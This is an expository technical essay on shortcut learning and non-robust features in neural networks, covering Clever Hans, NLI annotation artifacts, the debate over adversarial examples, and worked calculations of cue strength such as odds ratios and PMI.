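# Non-robust features in neural networks: lexical, style and positional shortcuts as a cause of out-of-distribution failure

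## The argument in brief and the ideas it rests on

A neural network learns a task from examples. To train one to sort film reviews into positive and negative, a developer collects reviews that people have labelled and runs a procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters) until its answers mostly match the labels. Such networks often score well on new examples from the same source but much worse on examples from elsewhere. One explanation is that they learn non-robust features, which are properties of the input that predict the label in the training data but not in data from other sources.

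Here, a feature is any property of the input that a model computes and that can affect its output, such as a sentence's meaning or length. A feature is robust if it stays linked to the correct label when the data change in the way under discussion, and non-robust if it does not. A cue is a non-robust feature that someone can identify and name, such as the word "not" or the first sentence of a passage. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a cue instead of performing the intended task.

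### Training and testing

Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given N examples, each with an input xᵢ and a label yᵢ, it searches for the parameters θ that make the average error smallest:

θ* = arg min (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ; θ) is the model's output and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the label. Nothing in the formula depends on why a feature predicts the label. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) therefore conclude in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* that minimising average error leads a model to use any feature that is informative on average, whether or not its link to the label will last.

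Language models usually go through two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict words in a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller labelled dataset for one task. Researchers who study shortcuts often use BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) because these models are small enough to fine-tune many times.

A test is in-distribution when its inputs and labels follow the same distribution as the training data, so that P_test(X, Y) = P_train(X, Y), and out-of-distribution (OOD) when the two distributions differ. Developers usually get an in-distribution test by shuffling one dataset and setting part of it aside. The test part then contains the same cues as the training part, so relying on those cues doesn't lower a model's test accuracy. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) adds that shuffling destroys information,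 because it mixes together sources, such as different writers in a collection of handwriting, whose differences would have shown which correlations between inputs and labels are stable.

Much of the evidence comes from a few tasks. In natural language inference (NLI), a model classifies whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. In extractive question answering, a model marks the words in a passage that answer a question. In preference scoring, a reward model gives numerical scores to another model's answers. It is trained on prompts that each come with an answer people chose and one they rejected, and it should score the chosen answer higher.

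### From Clever Hans to shortcut learning

The best-known precedent is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic before German audiences in the early 1900s, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes fitting the horse with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made unknowingly when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst reasoned that if this explanation was right, Hans should fail when a questioner deliberately held still, and anyone who knew the signal should be able to make him respond at will. He reported that both were true.

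Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped scattered cases of the same kind in machines under the name shortcut learning. Their simplest demonstration is a small network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned to use location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) each fit every training image, so nothing in the data showed that people meant shape.

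Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" to mean a rule that passes an in-distribution test but fails an OOD one. A rule that fits the training examples but fails even the in-distribution test is a case of overfitting instead. They also recommend a principle adapted from animal psychology, that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score equally well. This is a sensible default, but it cannot establish that any particular model uses a shortcut.

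For text, the standard survey is by Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, which *Communications of the ACM* published in 2024. It sorts the features that a model captures into useless, robust and non-robust ones, and describes four common forms that non-robust features take:

- **Lexical bias:** particular words go with particular labels, as when a negation word in an NLI example goes with "contradiction".
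- **Overlap bias:** the words that two parts of the input share, such as a question and a passage, stand in for the relation between them.
- **Position bias:** the answer tends to sit in the same place, for instance always in the same sentence of the passage.
- **Style bias:** the manner of writing predicts the label independently of what the text means.

A feature is robust or non-robust only relative to a particular change in the data, so the division between the two groups is less fixed than it looks. Du and colleagues mainly surveyed models with fewer than a billion parameters, fine-tuned for a single task, and discussed larger ones such as GPT-3 only briefly near the end. Current systems are far larger and mostly work from instructions, so the survey's conclusions need to be tested separately on them.

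### The four premises

As an account of why models fail on OOD data, the explanation comes down to four premises:

1. The training data contain cues that predict the label.
2. Models trained on those data come to rely on the cues.
3. The link between cue and label changes in the new data.
4. That reliance, and not something else about the new data, produces the failure.

The first three can be true even if the fourth is false. For example, a model may rely on a cue and be applied to data where that cue is misleading, but still make most of its mistakes because the new texts contain words that were rare in its training data.

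### A worked example

Suppose a task has two equally common labels, "contradiction" and "no contradiction", and a negation word in the second sentence is a cue for "contradiction". The cue matches the label in 90% of the training data. The model can also predict the label from the meaning of the sentences, and this prediction is correct in 80% of cases. Assume also that the two signals are independent given the label, so contradictions that the model misclassifies from meaning are as likely to contain a negation as those it classifies correctly.

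An agreement rate of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and one of 80% to odds of 4 to 1. The log odds are ln 9 = 2.20 for the cue and ln 4 = 1.39 for the meaning. Under independence, these log odds add. When both point to "contradiction", the total is 3.58, or odds of 36 to 1. When they disagree, the total favors the cue's label by 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, or odds of 9 to 4. The most accurate classifier for these data therefore always gives the label the cue indicates, and the meaning affects only its confidence.

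Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 1,000 training examples, the cue and the meaning are both right in 720 and both wrong in 20. They disagree in the remaining 260, where the cue is right 180 times and the meaning 80 times. A model that switched from the cue to the meaning would make 100 more mistakes, so ERM, which minimizes training error, favors the cue.

Now let the link between cue and label change while the model stays as it is.

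| Accuracy of | Training data (cue agrees in 90%) | Cue uninformative (50%) | Cue reversed (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best classifier for the training data | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| The meaning alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The classifier falls to 10% although its reading of the meaning is as good as before.

If the cue agreed with the label in only 75% of training cases, its log-odds would be ln 3 = 1.10, less than the 1.39 for the meaning. The best classifier would then follow the meaning whenever the two disagreed, and would keep its 80% accuracy however the cue changed. But two independent cues of that strength, pointing the same way, add up to 2.20, so the classifier would follow them over the meaning. Many weak cues in a dataset can therefore be as much of a problem as a single strong one.

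Real networks come close to this arithmetic. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled images of handwritten digits as low (0–4) or high (5–9), then flipped a quarter of the labels, so that shape could predict the label only 75% of the time. They coloured the digits red or green so that colour agreed with the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of another, but in only 10% of the test set. A network trained the standard way scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. The same kind of network, given the images without colour, scored 73.0% on the test set.

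Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced this experiment to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and worked out what ERM learns. The learned model's answers follow the colour bit, so they are wrong 90% of the time once the link between colour and label is reversed. In another case, shape was the stronger signal, agreeing with the label 90% of the time against 75–80% for colour. The model's answers then followed shape, so reversing colour did not change them, but the average loss still rose from about 0.15 to 0.28 because colour continued to affect the size of each output.

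In the worked example, the cue helps because the classifier reads the meaning imperfectly. When a robust feature completely determines the label, a cue cannot improve the best classifier. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) reports that models still rely on shortcuts in such tasks, which suggests that the training procedure is a further cause, for example through a bias towards simple features.

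### What evidence each premise needs

Counting can show whether the training data contains cues (premise 1). A common measure is the odds ratio, which is the odds of a label when the cue is present divided by the odds when it is absent. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports an odds ratio of 2.86 between the word "never" and the label "contradiction" in MNLI, a large crowdsourced NLI dataset. Another method is the partial-input baseline, a model given only part of each example, such as the hypothesis without the premise. If it beats chance, that part contains clues to the label.

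Counting cannot distinguish a cue from the substance of the task. Ravuru and Srivastava found average odds ratios of around 5 for words in two sets of film reviews, but those words predict the sentiment because they express it. Counting also requires access to the training data. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), a study of links between sentence patterns and subject areas, calls its results on GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because the researchers could not confirm whether those models were trained on the dataset in question.

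Showing reliance (premise 2) requires an experiment on the model, just as Pfungst needed one on the horse. Ravuru and Srivastava selected ten cues that predict labels in MNLI. They had a language model rewrite examples to remove the cue while preserving the relation between the two sentences, then measured whether the trained model's probability for the associated label fell. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six, although both had learned from the same data. Neither model relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, which had an odds ratio of 10.01. A cue's strong association with a label is therefore poor evidence that a model relies on it. The measured effects are upper bounds, because removing one cue can change other properties of a sentence and 6 of 100 audited edits did not preserve the correct label.

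Researchers often assume that the link between cue and label has changed (premise 3) whenever the test data come from a different dataset. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for extractive question answering in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*. They ranked models trained on SQuAD, a standard dataset for the task, by their scores on each of five OOD datasets, and compared these rankings with one based on how much accuracy the models lost when known shortcuts did not work. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the agreement was 0.09 for NaturalQuestions and 0.25 for SearchQA, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary in-distribution test. Part of the reason is that the datasets share cues. Models trained on SearchQA or TriviaQA, another of the five, depended on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as heavily as a model trained on SQuAD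 itself. On such data a shortcut may even raise the OOD score. Testing premise 3 therefore requires measuring the link between cue and label directly in the new data.

The causal claim (premise 4) is the hardest to support, because OOD data differ from training data in many ways at once. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2023) distinguish failures caused by shortcuts from those caused by variation in the data, such as an unfamiliar subject area, annotation mistakes or a different set of labels. Telling the two apart requires a comparison in which only the cue differs. The experiment with colour removed from the digits is one such comparison, and the network that could not see colour scored 56 points higher than the one that could on the same test images.

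*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) makes a similar comparison with a language model. It fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on reviews in which any mention of ambiance went with a sentiment score of 3 or 4, then tested the model on reviews with the link reversed. The model was less accurate than a copy fine-tuned without the planted link. The experimenters had added tags naming the concepts in each review to make the cue easy to learn, so the result is stronger evidence about conspicuous cues than about faint ones.

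In both experiments the researchers planted the cue themselves, so they could also leave it out. Natural datasets have no matching version without the cue. Researchers have to approximate one by editing the cue out of examples, or by comparing examples where the cue agrees with the label to those where it conflicts. The two sets may then differ in more than the cue.

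## What makes a feature non-robust

Researchers use "non-robust" in two senses. It can mean that a feature stops reliably predicting the label when an input is altered slightly, or that it does so on inputs from another source. A feature can be robust in either sense without being robust in the other.

### Small perturbations

One definition of a non-robust feature comes from research on adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network misclassify an input it had classified correctly. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these mistakes arise because networks rely on patterns that help predict the correct label but that small changes to the input can disrupt.

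They set out the idea for a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is a function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

Here E is the average over the data distribution. The product y · f(x) is positive whenever the feature has the same sign as the label, so the average measures how well the feature predicts the label. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

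E[inf y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with the infimum over all δ in Δ(x)

Here δ is a perturbation, or change to the input, and Δ(x) is the set of perturbations an adversary may make, such as all those that change no pixel by more than a small amount ε. The infimum (inf) is the lowest value that any allowed perturbation can produce. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0, so an adversary can remove or reverse its correlation with the label.

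A feature can predict the label better than another feature and still be easier for an adversary to reverse. Suppose an image has a label y of +1 or −1 and one strong pixel, also +1 or −1, that matches the label 90% of the time. The pixel's usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and an adversary who can move each pixel by at most 0.04 can lower that only to 0.76. Suppose the image also has 10,000 faint pixels, each equal to 0.02y plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One faint pixel is almost useless, but the sign of their sum gives the right label about 98% of the time, and the scaled sum has a usefulness of 0.89. If the adversary shifts every faint pixel by 0.04 against the label, each averages −0.02y instead of 0.02y, and the usefulness of the scaled sum drops to −0.89.

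*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives the general rule for features that are weighted sums of pixels. Robust usefulness equals ordinary usefulness minus ε times a factor that depends on how much small pixel changes add up. In the made-up image, that factor is 1 for the strong pixel and about 45 for the sum of the faint ones.

### New distributions

Du and colleagues use the other definition, which concerns data from a new distribution. In the notation above, a feature is non-robust if E[y · f(x)] is positive on the training distribution but zero or negative on the new one, even when no adversary has altered the inputs. Du and colleagues add that these features also leave models open to adversarial attacks, but a feature can have either weakness without the other.

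Suppose the answer in a question-answering dataset is always in the first sentence of the passage. Replacing a few words with synonyms does not move the answer, so position still perfectly predicts which sentence contains it under that kind of perturbation. Position no longer does so when the passages come from a source where answers appear elsewhere.

The word "amazing" signals praise in reviews of films, restaurants and hotels, so its link to the label holds when the source of the reviews changes. But an adversary who can change one letter in each word could reverse that link by misspelling "amazing" in every positive review and leaving it intact in the occasional negative one ("hardly amazing"). The correctly spelled word would then appear only in negative reviews.

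### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues wanted to know whether fragile features carry real information about the label or are accidents of one trained network. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, trucks and frogs, and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the photographs.
2. For each training image they chose a target class t. In one version t was random. In the other it depended on the true class by a fixed rule, so that, for example, every cat received the same wrong class.
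3. They perturbed the image until the classifier assigned it to t, while keeping the perturbation too small for people to notice.
4. They gave the altered image the label t. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled.
5. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, a reduced ImageNet |
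|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random t and labelled t | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed t and labelled t | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Chance on CIFAR-10 is 10%. With random targets, the visible content of an image had almost no relation to its label, so the network had to learn mainly from something else. The fixed targets were a harder test, because a network that learned from visible content would have learned to put images that look like cats in the wrong class, and would have scored close to zero on ordinary photographs. The network scored 43.7%, so for many images, patterns that people cannot see influenced its prediction more than the visible content did.

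The test photographs were unaltered, so the invisible patterns occur in ordinary images and correlate with the correct class there. They are therefore regularities of the data rather than quirks of one network. The experiment shows that these patterns are fragile under perturbation. It does not show whether they would also predict the class in photographs from other sources, because the test photographs came from the same source as the training ones.

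### Leakage and bugs

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published comments on this work, with replies. One comment, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), examined the random-target images. A perturbation towards "cat" might very slightly strengthen visible, robust signs of a cat, and a network could learn from them. Goh tested this with a linear model that used only ten features he could prove to be robust. When trained on the random-target images, the model reached 23.5% accuracy on the ordinary test set, so robust features account for part of the result. Their true share may be larger, because a linear model picks up only some of the robust information in the images. When trained on the fixed-target images, the same model scored 6.81%, which is below chance.

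Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues explain in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they built the fixed-target dataset because of this concern. When labels are random, a robust feature starts with zero correlation to the label, so even a slight perturbation makes the correlation positive. In the fixed-target dataset, every cat carries the same wrong label, so the robust features start out strongly correlated with that label, and a small perturbation cannot reverse this. The 43.7% on that dataset is therefore better evidence for invisible features than the 63.3% with random labels.

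Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no such features. He perturbed images to fool one network while ten others, trained on the same photographs from different random starting points, still classified them correctly. These images fooled their target 98.6% of the time but produced the intended mistake in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard adversarial examples. He then repeated the relabelling experiment, shifting each label to the next class, and scored the new networks on both the true and the shifted labels.

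| Perturbation method | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, small limit on each pixel | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, small limit on each pixel | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, limit on total change | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on total change | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on his images learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels, as a person would. When the change to each pixel was limited, networks relied more on visible content than on invisible patterns even for ordinary adversarial examples, so which of the two a network relies on more depends on how the experimenter makes the perturbation.

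Nakkiran also built a task in which he argues no fragile feature exists. The images are all black or all white with some pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a large network until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, and its predictions then changed on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data, and became fragile by memorising the wrong labels.

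Engstrom and colleagues accept all this. They say they meant only that many adversarial examples exploit useful features, not that every one does, and that repairing a network's bugs will therefore not remove the problem. They make the same point in a footnote to their paper, citing Nakkiran's images as an example.

Nakkiran calls the definition itself vacuous, because for every robust feature one can write down a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. Goh constructs such features by mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. In the made-up image, adding the strong pixel to a scaled sum of 10,000 pixels of pure noise gives a feature with a usefulness of 0.57, which falls to −2.29 after perturbation. This mixture meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although everything informative in it comes from the robust pixel. Engstrom and colleagues accept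 this but argue that such mixtures cannot explain the experimental result. In a fixed-target dataset, the perturbation would flip only the useless part and leave the informative part tied to the wrong label, so the trained network would fail on ordinary photographs. This reply defends the finding, but the definition is still too broad to pick out the features that the finding is about.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tries to classify individual adversarial examples into the two types. The researchers trained four extra copies of a network from different random starts and measured how far their combined output moved when an image was perturbed. They then divided this by the typical distance between unaltered images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the copies also assign the perturbed image to a different class, so the perturbation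 has changed a feature they share. A value near 0 indicates what the researchers call an adversarial bug, a weakness specific to one network.

On CIFAR-10, when the attacker could change each colour value by 1 step out of 255, 64.3% of the successful attacks had a value below 0.10. The share fell to 39.6% at 3 steps, 14.5% at 5 and 0.2% at 8, so very weak attacks mostly exploit bugs and stronger ones mostly exploit features. Crawford and colleagues also repeated the relabelling experiment and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. With Nakkiran's kind of perturbation, the figures fell to 11.3% and 7.8%.

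Training with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours parameters that can change slightly with little effect on the loss, supports the distinction. It cut the share of bugs at 1 step from 64.3% to 27.8%, but did not increase the size of perturbation an attacker needed to alter shared features. The measure assumes that copies of a network trained from different initialisations learn the same features. Crawford and colleagues also expect no sharp boundary between the two kinds.

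### Are the invisible features useful for anything else?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features help when a network learns without labels. They built images containing only robust or only non-robust features and trained networks on them with ordinary labelled training and with three methods that use no labels: contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match altered copies of the same image; masked-image modelling, which has it fill in hidden patches; and diffusion, which has it remove noise. They then fitted a simple classifier on top of each network and divided its accuracy by the same method's accuracy with natural images.

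On CIFAR-10, this ratio was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust ones for the method that did worst. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger dataset, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 under training with labels and only 0.074 under contrastive learning. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that an attacker plants in training images to trigger a chosen label.

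The result narrows the 2019 claim but doesn't overturn it, because the features still predict the labels of unaltered photographs, unlike a planted pattern. Li and colleagues add that whether a feature is "useful" depends on the learning method as well as the data.

Li and colleagues also challenge a companion experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues built a dataset meant to keep only robust features and reported that ordinary training on it gave a fairly robust network. Li and colleagues found little robustness under stronger attacks and inferred that robust features alone are not enough. Crawford and colleagues also found little robustness. At a perturbation size of 8/255, a network trained on such a dataset classified 2.0% of attacked images correctly, against 61.6% for one trained directly on adversarial examples. But they explain the result differently. Most of the successful attacks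 on the weaker network altered features that its copies shared, which suggests that it had found fragile features in the supposedly robust images.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that cleaning a dataset in this way is difficult because many fragile features respond to small parts of visible patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. To test this, they trained a network on images with fixed wrong targets, then tested it on images rebuilt to retain only robust features. If the fragile features had nothing to do with visible content, the network should have scored below chance. On a nine-class version of ImageNet it scored between 21.8% and 24.4%, where chance is 11.1%. The effect was much weaker on CIFAR-10, where it scored between 11.1% and 14.3% against a chance level of 10%. At least some features that fail the perturbation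 test are therefore parts of the object the network should recognise.

### Is "not" a spurious word?

This overlap between cue and substance is hard to avoid in language. The formula for robust usefulness keeps the label y fixed while the input changes from x to x + δ, which is reasonable when nobody can see the perturbation. In a text, however, changing one word is visible and may change the correct label. Deleting "not" from "the film is not good" makes the review positive, so a model is right to change its answer.

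Yet "not" is also the textbook example of a cue, since negation words often go with the label "contradiction" in NLI data. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest view of such words. They argue that in a language-understanding task every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if

p(y | xᵢ) is uniform for every single feature xᵢ

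On this view, if a score is meant to measure understanding, no single word in a text should help predict its label. With two labels, knowing that the text contains a given word should leave the odds at 50–50, because meaning comes from how words combine. "Amazing" can occur in a sarcastic review or after a negation, so a competent speaker does not decide from the word alone. The requirement does not apply to a developer who just wants to classify real film reviews accurately, and who has good reason to use the word as a cue.

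Real datasets violate the requirement, and Gardner and colleagues model how. Suppose a writer thinks of examples from a perfectly balanced distribution, but discards a negative one that contains "amazing" with probability r and thinks of another. Among the examples that remain with that word, positive and negative ones stand in the ratio 1 to 1 − r. The share of positive ones is therefore

p(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

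This is 50% if r = 0, 67% if r = 0.5 and 100% if r = 1. Collecting more data from the same writers doesn't change the bias, but makes it easier to detect. A word that appears with one label 52% of the time is 0.4 standard errors from an even split after 100 occurrences and 4 standard errors after 10,000.

When Gardner and colleagues ran a strict version of this test on SNLI, a crowdsourced NLI dataset, a very large number of words failed, including "for", "to" and "near". To check whether a model had learned the bias, they gave single-word inputs to a network trained on SNLI. The 50 words most strongly associated with a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the 50 words least associated with it. They acknowledge that single-word inputs are so unnatural that these results may be weak evidence of how the model treats those words in a sentence.

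### Informative or influential

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats very different correlations alike. He distinguishes whether a word carries information about the label from whether swapping the word for another would change the label. If no swap changes the label, the label is invariant to the word.

His example is a set of three-part sentences such as "the pizza / turned out to be / delicious". Suppose the reviewers mostly like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 80% of sentences about pizza are positive. "Pizza" is then informative about sentiment, but changing it to "sushi" in any given sentence doesn't change the sentiment. This is a spurious correlation in the classic sense, and it will mislead a model when the reviewers prefer sushi.

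Conversely, a word can pass the test for single-word correlations and still be indispensable. Suppose half the positive sentences take the form "is great" and half "isn't disappointing", while half the negative ones take the form "is disappointing" and half "isn't great". Neither the negation nor the adjective predicts the sentiment by itself, so both meet Gardner and colleagues' condition. But changing either one flips the sentiment of every sentence.

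Such balance almost never occurs. Suppose that people use negation in 5 of 100 positive sentences and 20 of 100 negative ones, because "isn't great" is a common way of being polite. Of the 25 sentences with a negation, 20 are negative, so the negation predicts the label 80% of the time. This correlation comes from ordinary usage rather than from annotators taking shortcuts. Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word will correlate with some label, and that only knowledge of the task can show which correlations are dangerous. He adds, as a rule of thumb, that word meanings are stable across sources but how often people use the words is not.

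The rule of thumb helps with "pizza" and "amazing" but gives a mixed answer for negation. The effect of "isn't" on an adjective is a stable fact about English, but how often people use it in complaints can vary between sources. The 80% link would disappear in a source with as many negated compliments as negated complaints. Eisenstein observes that neither of his two questions distinguishes the negation from the adjective, although many researchers would like a model to tie sentiment to the adjective alone.

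### Necessary but not sufficient

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give words like "not" a category of their own. They borrow two quantities from the theory of causation. In both, Y(…) is the label an example would have after someone changed the feature as stated:

- **Probability of necessity:** P(Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Y = y). Among examples that have the feature and the label y, how often would replacing the feature change the label?
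- **Probability of sufficiency:** P(Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, Y ≠ y). Among examples that have neither, how often would adding the feature produce the label y?

A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" has high necessity but low sufficiency. For example, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". A reader couldn't tell this without seeing the "not", but adding "not" to an arbitrary pair of sentences seldom creates a contradiction. Joshi and colleagues treat a feature as spurious to the extent that it is insufficient, and admit that by this standard almost every word is somewhat spurious. Estimating necessity or sufficiency also requires people to judge the altered examples.

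The distinction between irrelevant and necessary features predicts how models respond to attempts to remove a cue. Joshi and colleagues compared an irrelevant feature, a "!!" added to the end of MNLI hypotheses, with a necessary one, the share of words in the hypothesis that also occur in the premise. For each feature, they balanced the labels, trained RoBERTa only on examples with the feature, and tested it on new examples with and without it. Accuracy hardly differed for "!!". For word overlap, a model trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap had not predicted the label in its training data. This is probably because the two groups require different skills. Recognising that "the whole week" means "the entire week" takes knowledge of synonyms, while getting from "the northern part of Canada" to "a cold place" takes knowledge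 of the world.

Joshi and colleagues also erased each feature from the network's internal representation. Erasing "!!" did little harm, but erasing word overlap caused a large drop in accuracy on the examples where overlap is misleading. A model needs information about the overlap to avoid being misled by it. Another drawback of balancing the data, which they take from *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022), is that evening out the labels for one word may skew them for others.

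Necessary features are also hard to test. To check whether a model follows word overlap alone, an experimenter needs pairs with high overlap and no entailment, but these differ from other pairs in more than the label. Joshi and colleagues compared such pairs from HANS, an existing test set built to expose reliance on overlap, with those from MNLI's development data.

| Model | Accuracy on HANS, non-entailment | Accuracy on MNLI high-overlap pairs, non-entailment |
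|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

BERT seems to rely almost entirely on word overlap when tested on HANS, but mostly does not when tested on the MNLI pairs. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passives and sentences that begin with "probably", so part of BERT's low score on HANS may reflect unfamiliar grammar.

### Robust to which change?

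Each feature in these examples has a link to the label that survives some changes and breaks under others.

| Feature, and what it predicts | A change the link survives | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Faint pixel pattern, the class of a photograph | New photographs from the same source | A perturbation too small to see |
| First sentence, the place of the answer | Synonyms for a few words | Passages with answers elsewhere |
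| "Amazing", praise | A move from film to hotel reviews | A one-letter misspelling |
| "Pizza", praise | New reviews by the same people | Reviewers who prefer sushi |
| "Isn't", complaint | New reviews with the same habits of phrasing | Reviewers who negate praise and complaint equally often |

A feature is non-robust only with respect to a particular change in the data, so that change has to be specified. Ilyas and colleagues specify it with Δ(x), the set of allowed perturbations to an input x. The term "out-of-distribution" is too broad for this purpose because it covers every way in which two data sources can differ.

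For language, describing a feature as non-robust also requires specifying whether the correct label stays the same when the feature changes. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of test. An invariance test alters something irrelevant, such as a director's name, and checks that the model's answer stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest edit that reverses the true label, such as removing a "not", and checks that the answer changes. An invariance test on "not" would penalise a model for correctly changing its answer. The non-robust element in this case is the rule that "not" means contradiction, which a model can drop only by learning how the word combines with the rest of the sentence.

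## Lexical cues: single words and word overlap

A lexical cue is the presence of particular words, or word overlap between two parts of the input. Researchers have studied both kinds most closely in NLI, where the usual way of collecting data produces many such cues.

### How writers leave cues

The creators of SNLI showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write three hypotheses: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely not true. The creators of MNLI used the same method with premises from more varied sources, such as fiction, letters and telephone conversations. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, suggest that workers adopted a few habits to write quickly, and that these habits left traces, which they call annotation artifacts. In one SNLI premise, a woman who sells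 bamboo sticks is talking to two men on a loading dock. Its three hypotheses amount to the following:

- Entailment: the dock has three or more people on it.
- Neutral: she sells the sticks to support her family.
- Contradiction: she is not accepting any money for them.

The first hypothesis makes the premise vaguer, the second adds a purpose and the third adds a negation. Across the dataset, entailed hypotheses often contain general words such as "animal" and "instrument", which can replace "dog" and "guitar". Neutral hypotheses often contain modifiers such as "tall" and "sad". Contradictions often contain "nobody" and "no". They also contain "sleeping", which rules out almost any other activity, and "cat", probably because many of the photos show dogs.

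The instructions probably contributed. Their sample premise was about two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers included "There are animals outdoors" and a purpose clause, "to catch a stick". Both patterns are common in the finished dataset.

*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found that three NLI datasets written by language models also contain words that give the label away. One was the capitalised "There", a sign of entailment in these datasets but not in SNLI. The researchers suggest that the models copied it from examples in their prompts. Classifiers trained only on the hypotheses of one of these datasets did much better on the other two than on SNLI, so different language models may leave similar cues.

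### Measuring a cue

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) · p(class)) ]

This is zero if the word and the class occur together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they occur together more often. The odds ratio is another measure of the same association.

We can calculate both from figures that Ravuru and Srivastava give for MNLI. Their list of negation words includes "never", "no" and "not". A word from the list appears in the hypothesis of 31.6% of contradictions, and 53% of the hypotheses with such a word are contradictions. Their sample had equal numbers of each label, so 3,000 examples would divide as follows.

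| | Contradiction | Entailment or neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Negation word in the hypothesis | 316 | 280 |
| No negation word | 684 | 1,720 |

The odds of a contradiction are 316/280 = 1.13 with a negation word and 684/1,720 = 0.40 without one. The odds ratio is therefore about 2.8, which matches the published 2.86 apart from rounding. Contradictions make up 53% of the examples with a negation word and a third of all examples, so the PMI is ln(0.53/0.33) = 0.46.

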